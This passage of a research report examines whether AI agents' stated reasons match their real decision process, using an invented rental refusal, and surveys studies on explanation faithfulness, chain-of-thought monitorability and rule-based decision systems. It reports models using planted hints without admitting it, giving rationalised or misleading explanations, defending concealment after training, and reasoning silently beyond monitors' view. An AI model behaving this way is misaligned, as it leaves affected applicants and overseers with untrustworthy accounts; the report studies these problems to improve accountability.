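Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the decision, and the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. The correlation between changing the decision and being mentioned is then 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion would never omit a real influence, but it would score zero because its explanations wouldn't show which insertions changed the decision.

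Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit language models. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, an artificial edit can make the text so odd that the model behaves unusually, and asking for an explanation can itself affect the decision. These are good reasons to repeat each run, use realistic edits and include some edits that ought to make no difference, but they don't seem to justify giving up testing. If adding a comma to the application reversed the refusal, the applicant would learn something important about how the agent decides.

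### Influences that models left out

In a well-known 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions for language models, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The cues changed the models' answers, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the explanations generally rationalised the chosen answer without mentioning the cue. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints about the answer in prompts for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

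Those models are now out of date, and the test is becoming less informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted cues influence newer models less and less often. When a model ignores a cue, the test gives no evidence of how the model would explain an influence that did affect it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for influences that nobody planted, in tasks close to the rental case. Models screened job applicants for a recruiter, decided on loans and handled university admissions. The loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications. The method varies a concept in the applications, tests whether the decisions shift by more than chance, and discards any concept that the model mentions in its chain of thought. This leaves concepts that affected the decisions but did not appear in the stated reasoning, and the method found some in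 the hiring task.

Such a result can alert a regulator to favouritism that never appears in an agent's reasoning, but like other system-wide figures, it doesn't show what decided one person's case.

### Explanations that help predict a model

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. They started from a different idea of faithfulness, that an explanation which reveals how a model decides should help readers predict what the model will do in similar cases.

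They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. One of the seven datasets consisted of moral dilemmas instead. Five other models then tried to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, which differed in at most two features and, in the main datasets, came from real data. Each predictor made one attempt without the explanation and one with it. There were 7,000 pairs of cases. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

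Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. Written chains of thought gave similar results. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

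However, any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more than these replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with another model's. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But an outsider could have supplied most of the benefit by guessing what was likely to influence a model that gave this answer.

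Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The explanation sounds principled, and only the second case shows that GPT-5.2 did not apply the principle consistently.

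The more advanced models gave such highly misleading explanations roughly 6% to 9% of the time. If a landlord's AI agent did as well, 60 to 90 of every 1,000 refusal letters could seriously mislead their readers, and neither the landlord nor the applicants could tell which ones by reading them. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the average case and cannot offer the assurance that safety-critical uses may need. The average gain also varied widely by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on the moral dilemmas. Choosing between tenants involves both predicting who will pay and judging what is fair, so it is hard to guess how large the gain would be for that task.

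### What models know about themselves

Other research on self-knowledge is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews several encouraging results. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict that behaviour, and some models could describe a decision rule they had learned in training but never seen stated. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, the models predicted their own judgements no better than an outside model with equivalent knowledge did.

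Even an accurate report may be a good guess. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore sets four conditions. Suppose the agent reports, "I gave most weight to her income":

- The report must be correct.
- It must depend on the weight actually given to income, so that a different weight would have produced a different report.
- That dependence must run through the model's internals. The agent can't simply reread its earlier text and infer what it must have been doing.
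- The report must come from some internal representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

To test these conditions, the researchers altered a model's internal activity without changing the visible text, then checked whether the model reported an alteration and where it said the alteration was. The results support a limited form of introspection. But noticing that something has disturbed a calculation is much simpler than identifying which of thirty facts in an application decided the outcome, so success at the first is weak evidence that a model can do the second.

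### Accounts that change with wording and training

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether models' reports about themselves stay the same when only the surrounding language changes. Four leading models of late 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time with a new made-up requirement. With every action, the model had to rate its own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs offered a tool that was described as clearing the model's "internal buffers" and restoring "equilibrium" but had no effect on the task.

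The models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after they used this tool, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A plainly described status check had a smaller effect. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so the description caused most of the effect. Telling the models to ignore such language and rate only progress on the task failed to suppress the effect in two of the four models.

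The experiment is about reports of an inner state, not reasons for a decision, so it can't show that "income too low" is false. It is more relevant to the confidence entry in a decision record. If the credit agency described its service to the landlord's agent as "fully verified", the agent might report more confidence in the missed payments without having any better evidence that they were hers.

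Training and instructions also affect stated reasons. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each of three open models on ordinary social rules about fairness and cheating, and another copy on inverted, self-interested versions of those rules. They then set up 100 dilemmas. In half of them, an assistant in a personnel department discovers that favouritism decided an appointment and must either process the appointment silently or leak the information to the person who lost out.

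The original models tended to cite safety and transparency to justify their choices. The copies trained on inverted rules defended concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid trouble, sometimes in respectable-sounding phrases such as "setting boundaries". The operator's prompt could suppress this pattern or bring it out. The experiment shows how much an explanation can depend on training and instructions that its reader never sees. For example, a landlord could tell an agent to attribute every refusal to affordability, and the letters would look the same as honest ones. The experiment doesn't prove that the models' reasons were unfaithful, however, because their choices changed along with their reasons.

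Drawing on Bovens's definition of accountability, Nguyen and colleagues argue that even a rationale composed after the fact is useful evidence, because it reveals a model's priorities. Such evidence is useful to an auditor who can look for patterns across thousands of rationales, but an applicant has only one.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents working in pairs said about responsibility with what they did. The 800 agents, all created from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, played a game in which bolder moves earned more but carried a higher risk of a loss. Partners shared the result of each round and then divided the credit or blame. Among 764 humans who had played the same game, those who gave more weight to their partner's winnings were less biased in their own favour when dividing responsibility (a correlation of −0.25). The link was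 weaker among the agents (−0.15) and almost disappeared after controlling for how far apart the partners' choices were.

Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight. Their evidence is indirect, because dividing blame is different from explaining a choice. They also tested only one model, which is no longer recent. Still, if the landlord's agent and the credit agency's agent each said how responsible it was for the refusal, their answers would be a poor basis for deciding which agent to correct.

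### Training models to give faithful reasons

Training might improve explanations as well as distort them. Cheah and colleagues used the insertion test as a training signal for two small open models. They rewarded a model whenever its explanation mentioned an influential insertion or left out an uninfluential one. Faithfulness, measured by the correlation described above, rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training.

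In an earlier stage of the work, the researchers trained the models only to predict whether an insertion would change their own decision. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still failed to mention the influences they could now identify. So an agent might correctly answer "Would one fewer missed payment have changed your decision?" and still write a letter that gives income as the reason. A direct question about a specific change may reveal more than a general request for reasons, although the answer would also need checking.

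The improvement did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. Some of the training used neutral phrases at random points in the text, and some used statements of the user's opinion. Learning to disclose the influence of neutral phrases helped one of the two models slightly in disclosing the influence of the user's opinion, and there was no transfer in the opposite direction. A provider that trained its model this way would therefore have to test separately whether the model disclosed the effect of a surname or a postcode.

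### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A chain of thought can only reveal reasoning that the model writes down, and newer models write down less of the reasoning they need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from these tests that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

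One measure is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. A clerk could assess a rental application in less than 40 minutes. Maths problems and tenancy decisions are different kinds of work, but a current model could probably weigh up the whole application silently and write its reasoning afterwards as a formality.

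The trend follows from general progress and will be hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more reasoning without written text as they get better at predicting ordinary text, the basic aim of their initial training. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Later training can also make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the first finding and urges all leading AI companies to publish the same comparison for their own models.

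FINOS warns that some companies hide a model's written reasoning from their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined leading providers' documentation in May 2026 and found that the warning applies to them. OpenAI gave customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but for several models it sent neither unless the customer changed the default setting. A landlord who saves "the agent's reasoning" may therefore be saving a model-written summary, which might omit the missed payments even if the original reasoning mentioned them.

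### Explaining a decision from the model's internals

If the written account is unreliable, investigators could try to look at the calculation itself. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret. A common tool for making sense of them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as debt or family.

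Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used this tool to check chains of thought. They ran each question twice, once with a direct answer and once after written reasoning, and found the features that were active at the moment of answering both times. Next they removed those shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

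Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

If the probability of "refuse" dropped from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, Δp would be 0.6, and the shared features would account for much of the agent's tendency to refuse. A Δp near zero would suggest that the written reasoning was a rationalisation.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other features at random, which had almost no effect. So chains of thought often involve concepts that help determine the answer. But the amount of overlap between the two runs' features was a poor guide to how much those features mattered. Runs with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average effect. In individual cases examined more closely, some concepts that helped cause the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

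This work can't yet support the explanation the applicant needs. Wang and colleagues studied five small models on maths, logic and science questions, and only when the direct answer and the reasoned one agreed. The method needs full access to the model and a matching autoencoder, which a landlord who rents a commercial model doesn't have. It produces a set of features at each of the model's many layers, and somebody has to decide what each feature means. Like the methods that vary the inputs, it can't reveal that one of the missed payments belonged to someone else with the same name.

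A narrower and more realistic use is to test one specific suspicion. If an applicant suspected that her nationality had counted against her, a provider could in principle remove the features associated with nationality and see whether the refusal became less likely. Rerunning the application with a different nationality would test much the same thing, and for now it takes less work and is easier to understand.

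### Judging an explanation by its use

Herrewijnen and colleagues regard self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. They propose that researchers also ask whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better decisions and take effective action. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a human to weigh. A doctor, for instance, could ask a model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide. How the model arrived at its arguments hardly matters to the doctor, provided they are good and she can check them against the patient.

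The applicant is in a different position, because the agent has already decided. She could respond to "income too low" by finding a guarantor, asking for more hours at work or looking for a cheaper flat. But on the figures in the table, she would still be refused 18 times in 20 if her income rose to €2,900, and the namesake's payment would meanwhile stay in her file.

Herrewijnen and colleagues present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They add that self-explanations alone are insufficient where a system makes high-stakes decisions entirely on its own, which fairly describes an agent that refuses people homes.

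An agent's account is still a sensible place to start. It takes almost no effort to get, and evidence from Mayne and colleagues suggests that it usually contains some information about how the model decides. The landlord can test each reason in it by rerunning the application with that factor changed, then do the same for the other facts in the file that the agent didn't mention. In the invented results above, this took 80 runs of a single decision and pointed to the applicant's payment record rather than her salary as the reason, before any letter went out.

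## Designing the decision so that its stated reasons are the real ones

The landlord needed 80 test runs to explain the refusal only because he had replaced his formula with the agent's free judgement. With the formula, anyone could have worked out the reason from a few numbers. An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by designing the decision so that one calculation produces both the outcome and its reasons.

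This argument is older than AI agents. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should build models people can interpret, because trying to explain uninterpretable ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a "black box", a model that is secret or too complicated to follow. In one of its examples, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

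Lenders have long used interpretable models called scorecards, which add up points much as the landlord's formula does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that under US rules on credit scoring, a lender's stated reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender with a scorecard can identify those reasons from the points.

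But a scorecard can't read a payslip or a letter from an employer, and reading such documents is a large part of what agents do. Newer designs therefore have a language model turn the documents into facts, then apply explicit rules to decide what follows from them. The rule-based part of this approach is decades old. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) recounts how, in 1986, Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a computer program in formal logic. Language models can now draft such rules and fill in the facts, which people used to do by hand.

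### How VERDICT decides

VERDICT is a system for matching patients to clinical trials, which *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduced in September 2026. It relies on a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. It proceeds in five steps:

1. A language model breaks the trial's entry criteria into small conditions, such as "aged 18 or over", and writes down how they combine. Each condition keeps a link to the original text.
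2. A language model looks for evidence on each condition in the patient's record. If the record settles the matter, the condition is "observed". If the record is silent but a policy supplies a value (for example, "treat illnesses nobody mentions as absent"), the condition is "imputed". Otherwise it is "unresolved".
3. The solver checks whether the trial's requirements can all hold given the observed and imputed facts. If they can, the patient is eligible. The solver may give unresolved conditions whatever values help, so a gap in the record counts in the patient's favour unless a policy fills it.
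4. An optimising solver finds the assumptions and the pivotal conditions. The assumptions are the values that the unresolved conditions need to have. The pivotal conditions are the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision.
5. A language model puts all this into words. It has no power to change the decision.

For a patient whom the solver has rejected, the search for pivotal conditions can be written as:

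minimise the number of conditions with c_i ≠ v_i, subject to φ(c_1, …, c_n) being true

Here φ represents the trial's requirements, v_i is the observed or imputed value of condition i, and c_i is its value in the altered case. For an accepted patient, the solver instead searches for the smallest change that would break the requirements.

### The rental application as a set of rules

Suppose the landlord gives his formula and pass mark to a solver, which refuses the applicant because her figures cannot reach 60 points. The optimising solver then looks for the fewest facts that would have to change for her to pass, and changing her income, her credit score or her missed payments would each be enough. VERDICT's method counts the facts that change and ignores the size of each change, so these options tie and the solver returns whichever it reaches first. It may not return the missed payment,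 the option that would lead her to the error. The landlord could list every tied option, or give less weight to unverified facts so that the solver changes those first.

It matters even more how the rules represent the missed payments. If they are a single number, the credit agency's report settles it and the system marks "two" as observed. Suppose instead that the landlord makes it a separate condition that each payment belongs to the applicant. Entry B, the namesake's payment, matches her only by name, and the system could treat it in any of these ways:

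| Status of "entry B is the applicant's" | Points | Outcome | What the explanation can tell her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, citing the agency's report | 50 | Refused | The report lists two missed payments |
| Imputed, under a policy of trusting the report | 50 | Refused | The landlord assumed that entry B was hers |
| Unresolved | 60 | Accepted, subject to confirmation | The acceptance depends on entry B not being hers |

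The solver works correctly in all of these rows. Whether she gets the flat depends on the landlord's policy on unconfirmed information, and that policy matters only if someone made ownership a condition.

### The pivotal flip rate

If a system names the conditions that would reverse its decision, changing them ought to reverse it. VERDICT's developers turned this into a measure that needs no outside judgement of the right answer:

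Pivotal flip rate = cases in which the decision reverses ÷ cases in which someone changed the stated pivotal conditions

Suppose a landlord's AI system refuses 100 applicants and tells each one which obstacles led to the refusal. The landlord then reruns each application with those obstacles removed. If 60 of the applicants now get a flat, removing the stated obstacles reversed 60% of the refusals. This test checks the reasons the system gave people, unlike tests that plant a cue in the input.

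VERDICT is mathematically proven to reverse 100% of its rejections when the stated obstacles are removed, as long as the change is made directly to its formal representation of the case. To test matchers that use only a language model, the developers had one model remove the stated obstacles from each rejected patient's record and another model discard faulty edits. These matchers reversed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases.

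These figures are a little unfair to matchers that had only given their reasons, since a true reason for refusal need not be the only one. The fairest comparison is with a matcher that the developers asked to list the changes that would make the patient eligible. Its rate was 57.7%, so making every listed change still left more than four in ten patients ineligible for the trial.

VERDICT's rate falls to 84.3% when it has to read an edited record from scratch, as it would in practice. A clinician who audited a sample of the edits judged about 80% of them valid across all the systems, but only 7 of the 15 made for VERDICT. After correcting for invalid edits, the developers estimate VERDICT's rate at 80.9%, with an interval from 56% to 95%. The best language-only matcher gets 72.7% on the same basis, which is well inside that interval. The guarantee for the formal rules is solid, but the experiment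 doesn't firmly establish that the whole system is more faithful than its best competitor. The experiment also tested only refusals that should become acceptances, not the reverse.

### Accuracy and consistency

Explicit rules did not make VERDICT less accurate. The developers measured accuracy by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted patients who were eligible with the share of eligible patients who were accepted. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT scored 0.900 using GPT-4.1, against 0.884 for the best language-only matcher. A panel of five GPT-5 judges supplied the reference answers for those pairs. On 363 pairs with official human judgements, VERDICT scored 0.828 using GPT-5-mini, against 0.776. An earlier system that also used a solver scored 0.700 on those pairs, so using a solver does not by itself ensure accuracy. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini are now well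 behind the leading models, which may have closed the gap between VERDICT and language-only matchers.

The difference in consistency was larger. The developers wrote a policy for handling missing information and checked how often each language-only matcher reached the decision the policy required. With the policy in the prompt, the matchers did so in 65% to 68% of cases. Even when the developers gave them the results of applying the policy to every condition, they did so in only 71% to 81%. With such a matcher, two applicants with the same gap in their files could get different answers. VERDICT applies the policy the same way every time, provided it has identified the facts and conditions correctly.

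A language model's behaviour can also change without notice, whereas a written rule stays the same until somebody edits it. Simpson and colleagues tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven scenarios about an invented law on spacecraft crews, and it got none of them right in 70 further attempts. By April, the model offered under the same name passed most of them. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is piloting a rule-based alternative, but their point holds regardless. Someone the model wrongly refused in March could not have known that it would accept the same application in April.

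In blind comparisons with a published matcher, a clinical reviewer preferred VERDICT's explanation for 13 of 16 pairs and called the other three ties. Against the developers' own best prompt, VERDICT won 11 of 16, tied two and lost three. The samples were small and chosen to include many cases where the systems disagreed, and the reviewers were co-authors of the paper.

### What the guarantee leaves out

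VERDICT's guarantee covers only what happens after a language model has translated the documents. In an audit by another language model, 328 of 348 trial criteria (94.3%) were fully correct. The audit also found incomplete ranges, such as "aged 18 to 65" translated as "at least 18". Such an error affects everyone who applies to the trial, but it is easier to find and fix than an intermittent one.

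VERDICT's answer differed from the official one on 59 of the 363 pairs. The developers traced 31 of these differences to its assumptions about information missing from the record, and only 10 to faulty translation. Another 14 arose because the official judgements were based on a broader standard than strict eligibility.

In one published example, VERDICT relied largely on assumptions to declare a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial of patients with a blood clot in the lung. His record confirmed little beyond his age and sex, and VERDICT listed 12 items to confirm at his visit. That is reasonable for deciding whom to invite for screening, but a landlord about to hand over the keys would want a stricter policy. A strict policy counts against people with few records, such as someone who has just arrived from abroad. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*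 acknowledges that this choice is a value judgement, and that using synthetic patients made it impossible to measure the effect on different groups. The records were also short and tidy, with a median of 70 words in the larger benchmark.

A formal derivation may even make readers less careful, because it looks like proof of the whole decision when it proves only the last part. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes one safeguard. The model must support each fact with a quotation, and ordinary software checks that the quotation appears word for word in the document. This catches invented evidence, but a plausible wrong value can still get through. The namesake's payment, for example, would pass because the agency's report lists it.

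The last step, putting the result into words, can also introduce errors. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring legal and similar arguments, avoids this by generating its basic explanations from templates. A letter about three numbers and a pass mark can also be written from a template, since it hardly needs a language model.

### Insurance, tax and benefits

*ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) applies the same division of labour to insurance claims, which are closer to the rental case. A language model translates a policy of 20 to 50 pages into logic once, a smaller model extracts the facts of each claim, and a solver decides whether the policy covers it. On 130 travel claims, the system was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 65.9% when the smaller model reasoned alone and 76.5% for a larger model.

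Peer and Stabinger then compared the translated rules with the original policy, without looking at the test claims, and fixed the clauses the model had left out and the terms it had defined ambiguously. Accuracy rose to 87.2%. Both researchers work for a company in the field and the data are private, so others can't easily check the result. But it illustrates how someone who knows the policy can find a mistake in explicit rules by reading them, and correct it for every later claim.

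The experiments by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, show how much depends on who writes the rules. They used 100 invented households and a simplified part of the US tax code, and counted an answer as right only if it was correct to the dollar. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
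| The model calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| The model writes both rules and facts as a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People write the rules; the model writes the facts, with similar solved cases as examples | 86 | 9 | 5 |

The model was right less often when it wrote the whole program than when it was asked directly for the answer. It did best when people wrote the rules, and the nine remaining errors must have come from the facts it supplied. If the program fails to run, the method gives no answer and the case goes to a tax professional, which is better for the taxpayer than a wrong figure stated confidently. The drawback is that experts have to translate the law by hand, although some have already done so for the French tax code.

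A solver can also check explanations of decisions that it did not make. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, did this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. They translated the agency's stated reason in each of 50 published appeal cases into logic, and a solver checked whether that reason could support the outcome under the regulations. To create faulty explanations, they reversed the outcomes, so that, for example, "your income is too high" accompanied an approval. The system classified about 98% of the explanations correctly, though it was less reliable at naming the regulation involved.

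A reversed outcome is an easy contradiction to spot, and the check takes the stated facts as given, so "Two missed payments leave you below 60 points" would pass. Still, an agency could use such a check to stop some legally baseless letters before sending them, whatever system made the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also point out that benefits systems built on explicit rules are often opaque because the regulations accumulate and change frequently. Rules help an affected person only if she, or someone acting for her, can obtain and understand them.

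### Decisions that do not fit rules

Rules work well when an organisation can state in advance which facts count and how they combine. Tax, benefits, credit scoring and many insurance claims are largely like this. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a message amounts to harassment, or whether a lukewarm reference should outweigh a good income.

An organisation can force such a decision into rules by presenting the judgement as a fact. Suppose the landlord adds the condition "the reference is favourable". The language model reads the letter and marks the condition as not met, and the solver derives a refusal. The solver's logic is valid, but the model's reading of the letter decided the case, and the model's stated reason for that reading may not be the real one. The landlord would have to test this judgement like any other by a language model, by rerunning it with changes. *LLM-Based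 Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system in which a model makes every judgement of this kind, checking the application against one rule at a time and justifying each result. A reviewer then has smaller claims to check, but each justification is still the model's own account.

If the organisation instead leaves the judgement out, some relevant facts no longer count. The landlord's formula gives no points for ten years of rent paid on time, so an applicant with that history and 59 points loses to one with 60 points and an eviction. A clerk might have noticed and made an exception. Because the written rule makes the omission visible, the applicant can argue that the rule is unreasonable, but she has to persuade someone to change it.

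A compromise is to let rules decide the clear cases and send the rest to a person. The loan system can return "missing information" or "manual review required" instead of a yes or no. In Peer and Stabinger's design, an insurer can require human review whenever the proof relies on a particular condition, such as a serious injury. The landlord could likewise require review of every refusal that depends on a payment record matched by name alone, as the applicant's did.

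## Passing reasons along a chain of agents and organisations

A landlord who refuses an applicant because of a mistake in a credit agency's records owes the applicant an explanation, but the agency holds those records. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. A company that connects its software to an outside AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the service retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result.

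*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses a system may not learn of a risk. The supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not realise that it has created one, or may have built something that is risky only when combined with someone else's technology. The rental case fits the third, since a check by either agent would have prevented the refusal.

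### Where the origin of the payment gets lost

The namesake's payment, entry B in the agency's report, affects three systems:

| System | What it holds | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Credit agency's agent | Entry B, found by name without a date of birth | Score 55, two missed payments (entries A and B) |
| Landlord's agent | Two entries from the credit agency | Refused on 3 March with 50 points |
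| Tenant-screening system | A refusal by a landlord | One earlier refusal |

The agency's agent reports entries A and B in the same way, so the landlord's agent gets no indication that B is a weaker match. The tenant-screening system then receives a record of the refusal that doesn't mention the payment. The record is true, because a landlord did refuse her, and he would confirm it to anyone who rang to check.

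Only the credit agency can correct the entry in the credit file. The landlord can reverse the refusal and report the reversal. The screening company can delete the refusal, but it has no reason to suspect a mistake. Only the applicant knows that the payment isn't hers, and she holds none of these records.

Language models readily lose information about how reliable a source is when they summarise. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, gave models sets of pages about invented facts. In 100 cases, every page ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weakness in 97 of them. But when it had to answer from its own summary of the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict on the source to the summary as a separate label reduced this to 3.

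Labels from Claude Opus 4.8, which were all correct for the weak sources, worked even better. With them, four older OpenAI models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. A fixed English sentence worked as well as structured data, so the benefit came from preventing the later model from rewording the verdict. However, when Jiao and colleagues deliberately used an unreliable labeller, the models followed its wrong labels in 159 of 164 cases. A label that wrongly described entry B as "matched by date of birth" would spread that error just as effectively.

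Newer models are better at spotting weak sources when they can read the pages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the mistake in none of the 100 cases. But no model can recover a detail that the sender left out, and each handover can lose another. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through five stages, with the same model at each. The share of outputs that remained equivalent to the claim fell from 75% at the first stage to 63% at the fifth, while unsupported details accumulated.

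### What to send with a decision

A decision record stays with the organisation that made the decision. The next system needs a shorter message with enough information to judge the decision and to recognise a later correction. In the rental case, the two messages could look like this:

| Field | Credit agency to landlord | Landlord to tenant-screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, with source and date | Entry B: missed payment reported by a phone company, retrieved on 3 March | Refused on 3 March; the result depends on entry B from the credit agency |
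| Assumptions | Entry B belongs to the applicant | The agency's entries are all hers |
| Uncertainty | Name matches; date of birth not checked | She has not confirmed entry B |
| Scope of authority | May report payment records; may not recommend a decision | May refuse her for this flat; may not rate her as a tenant in general |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, with a corrected report | Yes, until someone else signs the lease |
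| Contact for corrections | The agency's disputes desk, with a reference for entry B | The landlord, with a reference for the refusal |

If the uncertainty field had been filled in, the landlord's agent could have asked the applicant about entry B before refusing her. The message to the screening system doesn't have to include her income or even the nature of entry B, because a reference number is enough to link the refusal to a record that may change. Using the number also reveals less about her finances to another company.

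Jiao and colleagues also recommend recording how many independent sources support a claim, which would help stop the next landlord's agent from counting the namesake's payment twice.

Existing proposals for logging exchanges between agents focus on who did what. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests logging the identity of both agents, the task, the permissions, the time and the outcome. This log would show that the credit agency's agent completed its task, but it has no field for where a fact came from. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling agents, covers authority in more detail. Its log records everyone in the chain from the original requester onwards, the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, and the authority they had at the time. That would help establish on whose behalf the search was made, but not whether entry B was the applicant's.

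*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should shrink as its evidence gets thinner. The landlord could apply this by requiring human review of refusals that rest on a name match. The landlord would have to set this rule in advance, because an agent that has overlooked an assumption won't detect that its evidence is thin.

### Whose decision it was

When one agent relies on another, there are two main ways to assign responsibility for the second agent's decisions. It can rest with the first agent, and so with that agent's deployer, or with whoever held limited authority to make that particular decision.

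Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, favour holding the caller responsible for everything it delegates, even when a subcontractor is at fault. If the landlord loses money through the agency's mistake, he claims from the agency, which can claim from its own supplier. This is simple for the applicant, who deals with the landlord and needn't know how many agents took part. It also gives the landlord a reason to choose suppliers carefully, but it makes him answer for a search he couldn't see, and this problem grows as the chain gets longer. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes agents that split a goal into parts, delegate them and sometimes delegate again, so that one decision becomes a network of smaller ones that no single log entry can represent.

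A bounded delegation specifies in advance what each agent may decide. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), the authority may cover only certain matters, apply only under certain conditions, expire at a set time, allow only a fixed number of further delegations, or require approval from several people. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the agent's human owner issues a digital credential that names the agent and gives it permission for a fixed period. The owner can revoke the credential early.

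This approach puts responsibility closer to the people who controlled the decision, and an investigator can check whether an agent exceeded its limits. But an agent can cause harm without exceeding them. If the credit agency's agent had permission to report every record that matched the applicant's name, it stayed within its limits by doing so. The fault then lies with whoever set the limits, and the applicant would have to see the delegation to know whom to blame.

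The two approaches can work together. The applicant should be able to hold the landlord to account for the refusal without tracing the chain, and the landlord and the credit agency can use the delegation to settle who pays. The agency may also owe her a duty, since under *SCHUFA* producing a score can itself be a decision. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites company law as a precedent for groups of agents, because it makes a firm liable as a single entity. That works for many agents inside one company, but the landlord and the agency are separate legal persons with no firm above them both.

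Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains. At agreed points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. If the landlord's agent had reached such a point before using the credit report, the landlord would have had to decide whether to take responsibility for using it.

### Sending the correction forward

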